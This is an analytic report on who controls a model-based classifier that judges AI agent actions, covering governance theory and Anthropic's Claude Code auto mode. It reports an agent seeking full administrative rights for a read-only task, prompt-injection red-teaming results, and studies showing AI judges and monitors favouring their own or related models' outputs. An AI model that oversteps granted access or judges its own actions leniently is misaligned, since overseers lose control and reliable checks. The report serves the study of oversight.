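# Who owns and controls a model-based public classifier of AI agent conduct

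## What a public classifier of agent conduct is, and what its owner controls

A public classifier of agent conduct is a model that anyone can ask whether an AI agent may take a particular action. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as placing orders or moving money, without a person approving each one. The classifier compares the asker's description of the action with a written policy, called the rule text, and returns a verdict of permitted or forbidden. Many separate parties can then act on the same verdict. The agent's operator can block a forbidden action, and a bank, a website or a trading partner can refuse to deal with an agent that takes it anyway. No existing system does all of this, though several do parts of it. The likely owners of such a system are a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), a state, a consortium that sets technical standards,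 or a community that works on openly published models.

A classifier might receive a query about a large retailer's agent that chooses among thousands of suppliers based on price, quality and delivery record. The agent reads a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The query is whether the agent may comply, and the retailer's instructions don't cover the case. If the rule text has a clause against giving in to political pressure when choosing suppliers, the classifier can easily conclude that complying is forbidden.

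Suppose the official complains instead that the supplier treats its workers unfairly. That might be pressure, or it might be a useful warning. It may matter whether a court has found anything against the supplier, or whether people dispute the labour rules themselves. The clause no longer settles the question, but the classifier still returns a verdict. If the agents of a few thousand other retailers send the same query and act on the same verdict, the whole trade will in practice be following somebody's choice about an unsettled question.

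### How labels get force without police

The classifier in this example cannot fine anyone or seize anything. Any force it has comes from decentralised enforcement, in which many separate parties apply penalties, each for its own reasons, mostly by refusing to deal. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, have the most fully worked-out theory of how that can happen. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2012) presents the theory as a small game.

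The game has one seller, two buyers who pay in advance, and no court. The seller can sometimes save a cost c by performing worse for one buyer, for instance by using a slower carrier. Losing that buyer's business for a round may not be enough to deter the seller. If both buyers refuse to buy for a round, cheating is unprofitable when 2δ(P − c) > c, where P is the price and δ is the weight the seller puts on next round's money. So deterrence requires the buyer who was treated well to give up a round of trade over the other buyer's mistreatment.

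Two things make it hard for buyers to deter bad conduct by threatening a joint boycott. First, buyers judge by private standards. A late delivery ruins a firm that keeps no stock but hardly affects one with a full warehouse. Neither the seller nor other buyers can know these standards in advance. If two buyers threaten to boycott "whatever either of us dislikes", the seller can't tell what conduct to avoid, so the threat deters nothing. Second, boycotts cost money. Once a bad delivery has happened, the loss is sunk, and each buyer would do better to carry on trading.

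In the theory, a shared source of labels removes the first obstacle. Hadfield and Weingast call this source a common logic and, in later work, a classification institution. It publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not wrongful and has no other power. A merchant guild, a council of village elders or a supreme court can fill the role. Once everyone knows the labels, the seller can predict which conduct will bring a boycott and each buyer can predict when the other will join one.

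The second obstacle goes away because a missing boycott would change what the seller and the other buyer expect. Each buyer privately monitors whether the shared source is still worth supporting. If a buyer doesn't boycott when the labels indicate that it should, the others conclude that it has given up on the source. They stop expecting boycotts, and deterrence collapses permanently. Buyers therefore punish to maintain the belief that they still support the source, even though nobody in the model has a taste for justice.

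How closely must the source agree with a buyer's own judgement? Let θ be the chance that an undeterred seller wrongs the buyer in a given round, V the value of a good delivery, and r the share of those wrongs that the source also labels wrongful. A buyer who expects one boycott to restore deterrence for good should join it when

r ≥ (1 − δ)[(1 − θ)V − P] / (δθV).

With invented figures of V = 10, P = 6, θ = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 11%. At that level, a patient buyer would give up a round of trade to support a source that misses eight in nine of the wrongs the buyer cares about. The true threshold is higher, since the other buyer might drop out. The model also assumes that the source rules only when a buyer complains, so buyers lose nothing when it condemns harmless conduct. For agents, such losses would matter. Even so, the formula suggests that followers will tolerate a great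 deal of disagreement before they leave, which helps whoever runs the source.

### Why there can be only one source, and what it needs

Hadfield and Weingast hold that the classification must be unique, meaning that all parties consult the same source and get the same answer from it. If two buyers can read the same case differently and one doesn't boycott, the other can't easily tell whether that buyer has abandoned the source or merely thought this delivery acceptable. Buyers can then no longer make the inference that made punishing worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture, but do not prove, that there are sharp limits to how much ambiguity such a system can survive. They also use the need for a single answer to explain why a settled legal system usually has a single supreme court, which acts as a steward and can turn several possible answers into one.

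The other attributes on the list follow from the same mechanism. The source of the labels has to be stable, because a boycott today is evidence about tomorrow only if the labels keep their meaning. It has to be general, because buyers need to guess how it would label future deliveries that no past ruling covers. Clarity keeps those guesses consistent from one buyer to the next. Impersonal reasoning means that the same facts yield the same label whoever applies the rules, and neutrality means that the people who issue the labels have no stake in them. Without those two, a buyer would have to forecast the interests of whoever issues the labels as well as the content of the rules. Legal philosophers had long listed much the same features as marks of law, and the new claim is that self-interested traders would need them too.

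The theory has limits that bear on ownership. It proves that such an order can exist but does not explain how one starts. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) concede in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that they cannot yet say how to build legal order where it is missing. Such an order also does not protect everybody, because the source has to suit only the parties whose boycotts matter. In the 2012 article's illustration, if the two buyers belong to an elite and a third is a peasant whose business the seller can do without, the labels need not cover wrongs to the peasant. Similarly, a classifier of agent conduct could work well while serving only a handful of large platforms.

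AI weakens one of the article's arguments. Hadfield and Weingast doubt that a source could answer queries one at a time by reasoning nobody else can reproduce, partly because a single respondent would run out of capacity and partly because people would have to disclose business they would rather keep private. Their case for impersonal, reproducible reasoning relies on that doubt. A hosted model can answer a very large number of queries, so its owner is under less practical pressure to make the reasoning reproducible than a guild or a court was. Users of a hosted model would still have to disclose their business to it.

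Hadfield has since applied the theory to AI. In her talk *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), she described simulations in which software agents look to shared sources that her group calls altars. An altar has authority only because every agent knows that the others will consult it before deciding what to punish. She also suggested classification services that agents could query in real time, which are close to what this report calls a public classifier.

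In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose certificates and identifiers that would let other parties refuse to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. They note that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, and that rival groups may settle on incompatible protocols. A state can also make refusal compulsory. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a scheme in which developers would have to enter their most advanced models in a national register, and commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check it, possibly at every call to the model. The keeper of the register could then suspend a model's entry, and buyers across the whole market would have to stop using it.

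### A worked example: why nobody leaves

The following numbers are invented. Thousands of online shops consult one list of agents that a classifier has marked as rule-breakers. Each shop can refuse to serve a listed agent or serve it as usual. If at least 60% of shops refuse, the agent's operator corrects its behavior and each refusing shop gains 4. If fewer refuse, each refusing shop loses a customer and gains nothing.

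| | At least 60% of shops refuse | Fewer than 60% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| This shop refuses | +4 | −1 |
| This shop serves the agent | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance, as the shop sees it, that enough others will refuse. Refusing is then worth 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 20%. If shops generally put the chance at 15%, they all serve the agent, and if they put it at 30%, they all refuse. Either way, their expectation proves correct. An entry on the list moves p across the 20% threshold. The entry does not itself force shops to refuse, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the agent did anything wrong.

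Now suppose a better rival list appears, and each shop would get 6 instead of 4 if all of them moved to it. A shop that moves alone gets −1 instead of 4, because it refuses agents whom the other shops still serve. So every shop stays with the old list, even those that have read both and prefer the new one.

Suppose for simplicity that either nearly all the shops move or nearly all stay, and let q be the chance that they move. For a single shop, moving is worth 6q − (1 − q) and staying is worth 4(1 − q) − q. Moving is worth more only when q is above 5/12, so a shop would need to be about 42% confident that the others will move, more than twice the confidence it took to start the first list.

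This gap gives the owner the power to let the list get worse, or charge for it, until the benefit to each shop has dropped from 4 to just above zero. Even then, a shop that expects the others to stay has no reason to leave alone. The power is limited because lowering the benefit makes a joint exit easier to trigger. If the benefit of staying falls to 1, the confidence a shop needs to move drops to 2/9, about 22%. Three platforms that together make up 60% of the market could also agree in a phone call whether to stay or leave, and would then hold part of the power themselves.

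A fork is a separately maintained copy of a model or rule text that its new keepers can change. Forking does not by itself change these calculations. Someone can copy the classifier in an afternoon, but people would not expect everyone else to consult the copy, and that expectation made the original worth having.

### The parts that can have different owners

"Owner" is an imprecise word here because different parties can hold different layers of the same classifier, and each layer gives its holder a different kind of control over the supplier query.

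| Layer | What its holder can do in the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Rule text | Write, soften or delete the clause on political pressure |
| Training examples | Label sample messages from officials, and so fix where "pressure" begins |
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | Run the model, alter it, or keep a copy that nobody can withdraw |
| Hosting and updates | Swap the model overnight, so that yesterday's query gets a new verdict, or switch it off |
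| Defaults (settings that apply unless someone changes them) | Decide whether an unclear case counts as forbidden, and whether refusal follows automatically |
| Access and price | Decide who may ask, how often, and for how much |
| Logs | See which firms asked about which suppliers, and release or withhold the record |
| Appeals | Decide whether the supplier can contest a verdict, and who hears the case |
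| Funding | Threaten to stop paying for any of the rest |

Owners who want to look open tend to start by publishing the rule text, which is easy to do. Hadfield points out that terms as general as "due process" in AI constitutions, the documents of principle that some developers train their models on, have no settled application until some institution decides who may argue, what counts as evidence and how to resolve disagreement. The same is true of any rule text. In a classifier, the training examples and the weights mostly determine how the rules apply, so a party that controlled them could narrow the clause on political pressure to explicit threats without changing its wording. For this reason, proposals for Model Specification Institutions would have public bodies both write the rules and supply the examples.

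Default settings deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Most shops will never change them, so whoever sets them decides the outcome for most of the market. A company can control the defaults without owning any rules. Maintaining a list can be enough, as with the directory of bots and agents that the network company Cloudflare keeps. Access to the classifier also matters, because a supplier who cannot query it has to guess why orders have stopped.

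When something goes wrong, logs are the first thing outsiders need and don't have. Hadfield observes that what governments and the public know about advanced models is largely what private companies have chosen to disclose. Similarly, outsiders would need the owner's help to learn how often a privately hosted classifier changed its verdict on the same query, or which customers' agents it judged leniently. Publishing the weights would solve part of this problem, because anyone could then run test queries on a copy. But outsiders still couldn't tell which queries real users sent, or whether the hosted version is the published one.

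### Capture and legitimacy

A rule-applying body is captured when it comes to serve those it judges, those who pay it or those who own it. All three kinds of capture could arise in the supplier query. If a frontier developer owns the classifier and also sells the purchasing agent, a strict verdict makes its own product less useful. If large retailers pay for the service by subscription, they may lose planning permissions by following a verdict that requires them to resist a friendly official, and they can take their subscriptions elsewhere. If a government owns the classifier, the official who sent the message may belong to the party that appoints its managers. A quiet change to the training examples would be enough to favor that party, without any change to the rule text.

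The theory offers some protection here, though less than its list of attributes suggests. Hadfield and Weingast derive neutrality from the need to avoid ambiguity, because a source with a stake in its labels is harder to predict. This works well against a corrupt owner whose favouritism keeps changing, but less well against one with a steady, well-known bias, which everyone can predict and coordinate on. The requirement that labels stay close enough to the followers' own judgements limits a steady bias, but the figures above suggest that this requirement may be loose and may count only the followers whose refusals matter.

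An audience member at Hadfield's talk raised the related fear that people who control many agents would concentrate power, and that institutions that rely less on human participation could drift away from what humans want. Hadfield replied that aligning agents with human institutions does not mean giving agents a seat in them. That is a fair answer to a worry about agents as voters or jurors, but it does not address the worry about whoever owns the source. She did grant in the same exchange that societies have failed to build institutions able to control very powerful companies.

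Legitimacy differs from capture. A body is legitimate when the people it affects have good reason to accept its authority, based on who has a say in it, how it decides, and how well it performs. A developer's classifier might give the most accurate verdicts available but allow nobody outside the company a say. An elected government starts with a better claim to speak for people but may run a slow, disorganized service. An open community lets anyone take part, but those who participate are the people with time and technical skill.

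It also matters who counts as affected. In the supplier query, the retailer is a customer and the official has a voice in public life. The supplier neither owns nor uses the classifier, but bears most of the harm from a mistaken verdict. A survey of satisfied users would miss the supplier's complaint. Considering everyone affected may also have a practical benefit. Hadfield and Weingast report research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people were more likely to comply with legal rules when they believed the rules treated them fairly. Whether anything similar holds for software agents is unknown, but people still own the shops, and the finding may apply to them.

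### Whether the interpreter is the lawgiver

In a 1717 sermon, Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, argued that whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret any written or spoken laws" is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote them. If he was right, power over a public classifier belongs to whoever controls its verdicts, and it matters much less who drafts its rule text.

Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* takes the remark further, arguing that interpretation can amend law as well as make it, as when a court reads an unstated exception into a rule. Filling a gap is a milder act, though it still makes a vague rule specific. Suber also observes that because courts adjust a constitution case by case, people have less need to amend it formally, so their failure to amend it is poor evidence that they are content with the text. Similarly, if a classifier's verdicts have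 already moved away from its rule text, a lack of complaints about the text is poor evidence for its owner that people are content with it.

The best-known reply to Hoadly is by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Hart describes a game that people first play without an official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, since no player's opinion can change the result. But the scoring rule still applies, and the scorer's job is to follow it. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the ruling is wrong even though it is final.

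Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. A player who announces the score in that game can only be predicting the scorer, and no ruling can be mistaken because there is no standard to check it against. Rulings in ordinary games can be mistaken because the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, though it also has what he calls open texture, a fringe of cases that the words do not decide. A few bad rulings do not change the game. But if they become frequent, or the scorer repudiates the rule, and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket but scorer's discretion.

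Hart accepts that interpreters make law, and that courts have far wider power to do so than scorers, because later courts treat their decisions as precedents. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* also reads him as accepting that judges have discretion and denying only that this turns judging into a game where the score is whatever the scorer says it is. So his argument against Hoadly holds where a rule's meaning is settled, but he partly agrees with Hoadly where it is unclear.

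The size of the fringe depends on how the rules are drafted. Hart separates specific rules, such as a rule against killing, from variable standards such as "reasonable care", whose content is settled only in particular cases. "Do not buy from an unlicensed supplier" is a specific rule, while "Do not give in to political pressure" is a standard. A drafter who relies on standards leaves most of the lawmaking to whoever applies them.

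This dispute leads to a four-question test for lawmaking by interpretation. Lawmaking by interpretation happens when verdicts settle what the rule text leaves open and others must follow those verdicts as rules.

1. Does the rule text settle the case? Give it to competent readers who have not seen the verdict. If they divide, the point was open.
2. Do other parties treat the verdict as settling the next case of the same kind, because a contract or a law obliges them to, or because ignoring it costs too much?
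3. When a verdict goes against the plain meaning of the text, does anyone with the power to correct it treat it as an error?
4. Can the author of the rule text overrule a line of verdicts by rewriting the text, and is that author independent of whoever controls the verdicts?

When the text leaves a point open and others must follow the classifier's verdict, deciding that point amounts to lawmaking by interpretation. This may be harmless or even welcome, since somebody has to decide what counts as pressure. The third question identifies a worse condition: if verdicts against the text's plain meaning persist uncorrected and the market adapts to them, the classifier has become a game of scorer's discretion, and Hoadly was right about it. The fourth question is about the remedy. While a legislature can reverse a court, a company that owns both the text and the weights would have to reverse its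 own classifier's verdicts.

A clause against political pressure settles the case of the official's original message, so a verdict of "permitted" would be wrong. Readers would disagree over the complaint about unfair treatment of workers. If thousands of retailers' agents then dropped or kept suppliers according to the classifier's verdict, that verdict would become a rule about when a business may listen to a politician.

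An examiner can test a model in a way that no court allows, by submitting the same query twice and removing one clause of the rule text the second time. If the verdict should depend on that clause but stays the same, it came from the training examples or the weights rather than the rule text. But the examiner needs access to both the text and the model, and there must be a way to submit corrections. Hart's distinction depends on players who know the scoring rule and can say that the scorer got it wrong. If an owner keeps the rule text private, withholds the logs, or hears no appeals, outsiders can only predict the next verdict, like players in a game of scorer's discretion.

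## A frontier developer: Anthropic's action classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs the closest thing to a developer-owned classifier of agent conduct. It is part of Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its auto mode, a second model compares the agent's proposed actions with rules written in ordinary prose and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Anthropic makes both models, writes the built-in rules and sells the product.

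In one case at Anthropic, an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data. It tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and the classifier blocked it. The agent was doing its task, but with far more power than it needed. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, and tuned the classifier mainly to catch this behaviour and honest mistakes.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

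Claude Code originally asked its user to approve almost every command, unless the user switched all the checks off. By March 2026 users were approving 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a new setting between these two options.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any fixed allow or deny rules that the customer has set, then lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on. The classifier judges the remaining actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The classifier receives the user's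 messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to talk it into a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues and the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The rule text consists of lists that customers can edit, covering what to trust, what to block and what to exempt, and a fixed template around them that is the same for every customer. The template contains the model's instructions for working out what an action would really do and whether the user has authorised it. So a customer can forbid the deletion of shared files, but Anthropic decides what counts as permission to delete them. Under the template, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather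 than an order.

That second part causes most of the difficulty. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Whether vague consent counts is the kind of open question that the test for lawmaking by interpretation is meant to find, and one company's model settles it for everyone who uses the product. A user can reverse most verdicts by giving a more explicit instruction, which softens the effect.

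### Four levels of rules and who writes them

The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order.

| Level | Effect | Example | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | Always blocks | Sending private code or secrets outside the company | Nothing within auto mode |
| Soft denial | Blocks unless a lower level lifts it | Force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project | An allowed exception or an explicit request |
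| Allowed exception | Lifts a matching soft denial | Installing packages that the project already lists | A hard denial |
| Explicit user intent | Lifts any remaining soft denial | "Force-push this branch" | A hard denial |

Anthropic supplies built-in lists for the first three levels. A customer's administrators can add entries through centrally managed settings, and developers can add their own in a personal file. Claude Code merges all the entries. A developer cannot delete an administrator's entry but can add an exception that overrides an administrator's soft denial, and Anthropic warns that the result is "not a hard policy boundary". An administrator who wants a firm rule has to write a hard denial or use a separate kind of deny rule that Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

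The built-in hard list contains a single rule, which forbids sending data outside. A user can override the other rules by asking for the exact action. That makes sense for rules that protect users from their own agent, but some of the soft denials protect other people, such as colleagues whose jobs run on the same computing cluster. A user can waive those too, without the colleagues having any say.

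### Inheriting Anthropic's changes

Customers who write no rules get Anthropic's lists, including every later revision. To add rules and keep the built-in ones, customers put "$defaults" in their list, and Claude Code inserts Anthropic's current rules there. If they leave it out, their list replaces Anthropic's, and they become responsible for all of it.

The revisions to the built-in rules can be large. When auto mode launched, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, published extracts from the rules in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). One rule blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, since doing so skips review by colleagues. By mid-August, according to the version notes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default rules allowed such pushes, subject to checks on their content. A company that kept the built-in list therefore went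 from banning these pushes to allowing them in less than five months, without making any decision itself. It could restore the ban by adding a line of its own, but only if someone there noticed the change.

But most of the documented changes made the classifier stricter. Across the same versions, Anthropic added about thirty prohibitions, including ones against merging a code change that no human has approved and disabling tests that guard security. Many customers probably welcomed them.

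Anthropic could also change the verdicts that most customers receive without changing the text of the rules, because it controls the model that produces them. On 19 September 2026, it made a classifier on its own servers the default for Enterprise and API customers and for people who reach Claude through other cloud companies. On 24 September, it did the same for direct API users who had turned usage reporting off. Customers can choose which model runs the local version of the classifier but not the server version, though they can opt out of the server version in several settings. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off remotely. It does not publish the classifier's weights, whereas anyone can download those of OpenAI's classifier gpt-oss-safeguard.

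Anthropic decides how broadly a denial applies, and can change this in a software update. In September it began telling the agent that a denial covered the outcome the agent was seeking, as well as the exact command. It withdrew that message on 7 October, according to the product's change log.

Customers can at least get some explanation of why the classifier blocked an action. In September, most sessions showed only "Blocked by classifier". Anthropic now also describes denials that name the matched rule, and the user can print that rule's full wording. The user can then retry the action, add an exception or state the request more clearly.

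### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 7 August Anthropic announced auto mode would become the default, and from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in it. On 28 September Anthropic extended the default to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider. On 22 October it said auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the next week for Pro, Max and Team users.

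People who had chosen another mode kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. Administrators can set a different starting mode or remove auto mode.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the summer users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. The new default therefore did not displace careful human review. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude proposed, so they evidently do exercise judgement when the question seems worth their time.

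### The evidence and who paid for it

Anthropic hired the human testers, arranged the outside evaluations and published the results itself. Its main study used 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a request to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. The command would not actually run.

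The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

That gap is too wide for a minor flaw in the design to explain. But the people in the comparison had little to lose, because a wrong approval could not damage their own work. An engineer guarding a live database might do much better. Anthropic also doesn't name the vendor or say who chose the commands. If the person who wrote the rules chose them, the rules are likely to cover them. The study scored only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

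A second analysis covered real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The analysis is closer to real use than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

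Outsiders did more of the work in the other two tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks testing the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The use of unseen attacks makes this the best-designed of the four studies, though it measures improvement rather than the failure rate in ordinary use.

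Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. Codex has its own classifier, Auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and when it requests to act outside it, a separate Codex agent grades the request. OpenAI keeps the policy in a public code repository and lets companies and individual users customise it. Ownership is much the same as at Anthropic, since the company that sells the agent also supplies its classifier.

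Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, that used hostile text to try to redirect the agent. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, down from 19.03% without it. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Claude models with no checks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The results are therefore good evidence that the Claude models resist this kind of attack, but only weak evidence of whose reviewer is better.

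Anthropic says the results mostly measure the underlying models. It also discloses that the test left out each company's own browser safeguards, and that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out. The headline comparison does not include these caveats.

### Actions the classifier wrongly blocks

The clearest figure for wrongly blocked actions dates from March. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That rate is low for a single action, but if mistakes were independent, a session with 100 harmless actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block. A wrongful block usually requires only one retry.

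The quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, about nine of the 52 cases. Anthropic published both error rates and said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

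Anthropic, which owns the classifier, set that balance in the direction that makes its product smoother to use. A reasonable argument for this choice is that if the classifier blocked one harmless action in twelve, many users would turn it off and have no protection. But the people whom a missed action could hurt, such as the colleagues on the shared cluster, might have chosen differently.

The August announcement gives no updated rate of wrongful blocks. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, which may be right, but this figure doesn't show how many denials were correct. Anthropic says the most common wrongful blocks involve companies' own infrastructure, such as code repositories that nobody has yet listed as trusted.

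### If it judged other companies' agents

Auto mode is not a public classifier, because it serves only Anthropic's customers and judges only Anthropic's agents. A bank cannot use it to check whether another firm's agent behaved properly. It also doesn't depend on decentralised enforcement, since Claude Code enforces the verdict itself. In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, a shared source of labels has to give everyone the same answer, but auto mode may allow an upload at one company and forbid the same upload at another, because each company has its own list of trusted destinations.

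Anthropic has begun to apply similar checks to agents that its customers build. Since 4 November, its setup tool for such agents has applied a policy called "Judge risky actions" to their built-in tools by default. These agents still run on Anthropic's service, so this extends the same arrangement rather than moving towards judging agents that run elsewhere.

If banks and online shops began refusing any agent that Anthropic's classifier had marked as a rule-breaker, a wrongful block might cost a rival company a sale, whereas now the agent just has to retry. Explicit user intent could no longer settle whether an action was allowed, because the user's instructions might be what worried the bank. Giving everyone the same answer would mean removing, or at least shrinking, the customisable lists. Anthropic would also hold a record of what its competitors' agents were trying to do.

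Anthropic's commercial interests would also change if its classifier judged other companies' agents. Anthropic now gains when its own agents work longer without interruption. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, though keener users may have adopted it first. Anthropic also loses when an agent wrecks a customer's system, so its interests mostly align with the customer's. They would not align with a competitor's. Reading vague consent slightly more strictly for other companies' agents would help Anthropic's sales, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

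### Whether model judges favour their relatives

That kind of bias could arise without anyone at the company intending it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models summarise news articles and then judge their own summaries and those written by other models and people. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained two weaker models to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew as their recognition improved.

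The preference can extend to related models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained each small model on text written by one of several large models, then had the large models judge the small models' answers. The judges tended to favour small models trained on their own text, and also those trained on text from another model in the judge's family. The size of the effect varied considerably between pairs of models.

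Some of what looks like a model's favouritism towards its own answers is good judgement. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming problems with checkable answers. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a model had got a problem wrong, it still tended to prefer its own answer, and this bias was worse in the stronger models. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

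These experiments mostly concern written answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar et al., 2026) studied a situation closer to auto mode by testing models as monitors of coding and tool use. The monitors were more lenient towards an action when the conversation presented it as their own earlier step than when a user presented the same action for review. Telling a monitor that it was the action's author did not by itself make it more lenient.

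Auto mode's design should help here. The classifier is a separate model call, and it reasons at length before it confirms a block. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. This also removes much of the prose by which a model might recognise the work of a related model. But by default a Claude model still judges Claude's actions, and the first stage does so without any reasoning. Any action that stage clears goes ahead immediately.

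Anthropic's published tests don't show whether its classifier would treat other companies' agents the same as its own. The comparison with Codex was between whole products. A direct test would give the classifier the same actions under the same instructions, vary only which company's agent had produced them, and compare how often it wrongly blocked actions and how often it missed ones it should have blocked. The test would also need actions written in each agent's natural style, because a biased classifier might respond to the style rather than to a label. An outside body could run the test cheaply if it had access to the classifier.

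### Grok and the reach of an owner

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns the chatbot Grok, which replies to users on his social network, X. In 2025, Grok's answers showed its owner's influence in two public cases.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each question. The change, which bypassed the company's review process, instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI then published Grok's prompts and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, but did not name the person responsible.

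In July, soon after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction in the prompt that would explain it. He suggested that the model inferred it should consult Musk's opinion because xAI had made it and Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt.

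The July episode is more troubling than the May one for anyone who would trust a privately owned classifier. A published prompt would have exposed the May change, at least to people who checked that the published version was the one in use. In July the rule text contained no offending instruction, so anyone who inspected it would have approved it, and the owner's views would still have shaped the answers.

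Grok was answering questions in public, and people did not have machines set up to act on its answers. Its replies in May were so out of place that users noticed them within hours. If a classifier became slightly more lenient towards its owner's business partners, the change would be harder to notice, because each customer would see only its own verdicts and each verdict might look reasonable.

### The developer's case, and the outside checks

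Letting a developer run the classifier for its own agents has advantages. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents and can study real sessions, so it learns early how its agents go wrong. It also acts quickly on what it learns, as the thirty or so new prohibitions show. A standards committee would struggle to match that pace, and the delay would leave users exposed.

Liability and reputation also give the developer a reason to be careful. If Claude Code destroyed a customer's data, the customer might sue or switch to Codex. This incentive is weaker where the company shifts the risk to users. Anyone who turns off all the checks must first accept responsibility for what the agent does, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The incentive is also weaker for harm to third parties, who can't cancel a subscription because they aren't customers. And an owner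 that wants to keep its rules may still come under outside pressure, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The best part of this case is probably the user's power to override the classifier. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and a company can replace nearly all the lists. Customers can also rely less on the classifier by using a sandbox, which limits the agent's access to files and the network by fixed rules. Willison wrote at the launch that he prefers this, because he distrusts AI-based protection against hostile instructions when a model may answer the same question differently each time. A sandbox can't tell whether the user meant to authorise a deletion, but it leaves its maker much less to interpret. However, these options are open only to the customer, and wouldn't help the operator of an outside agent that the classifier had marked as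 a rule-breaker.

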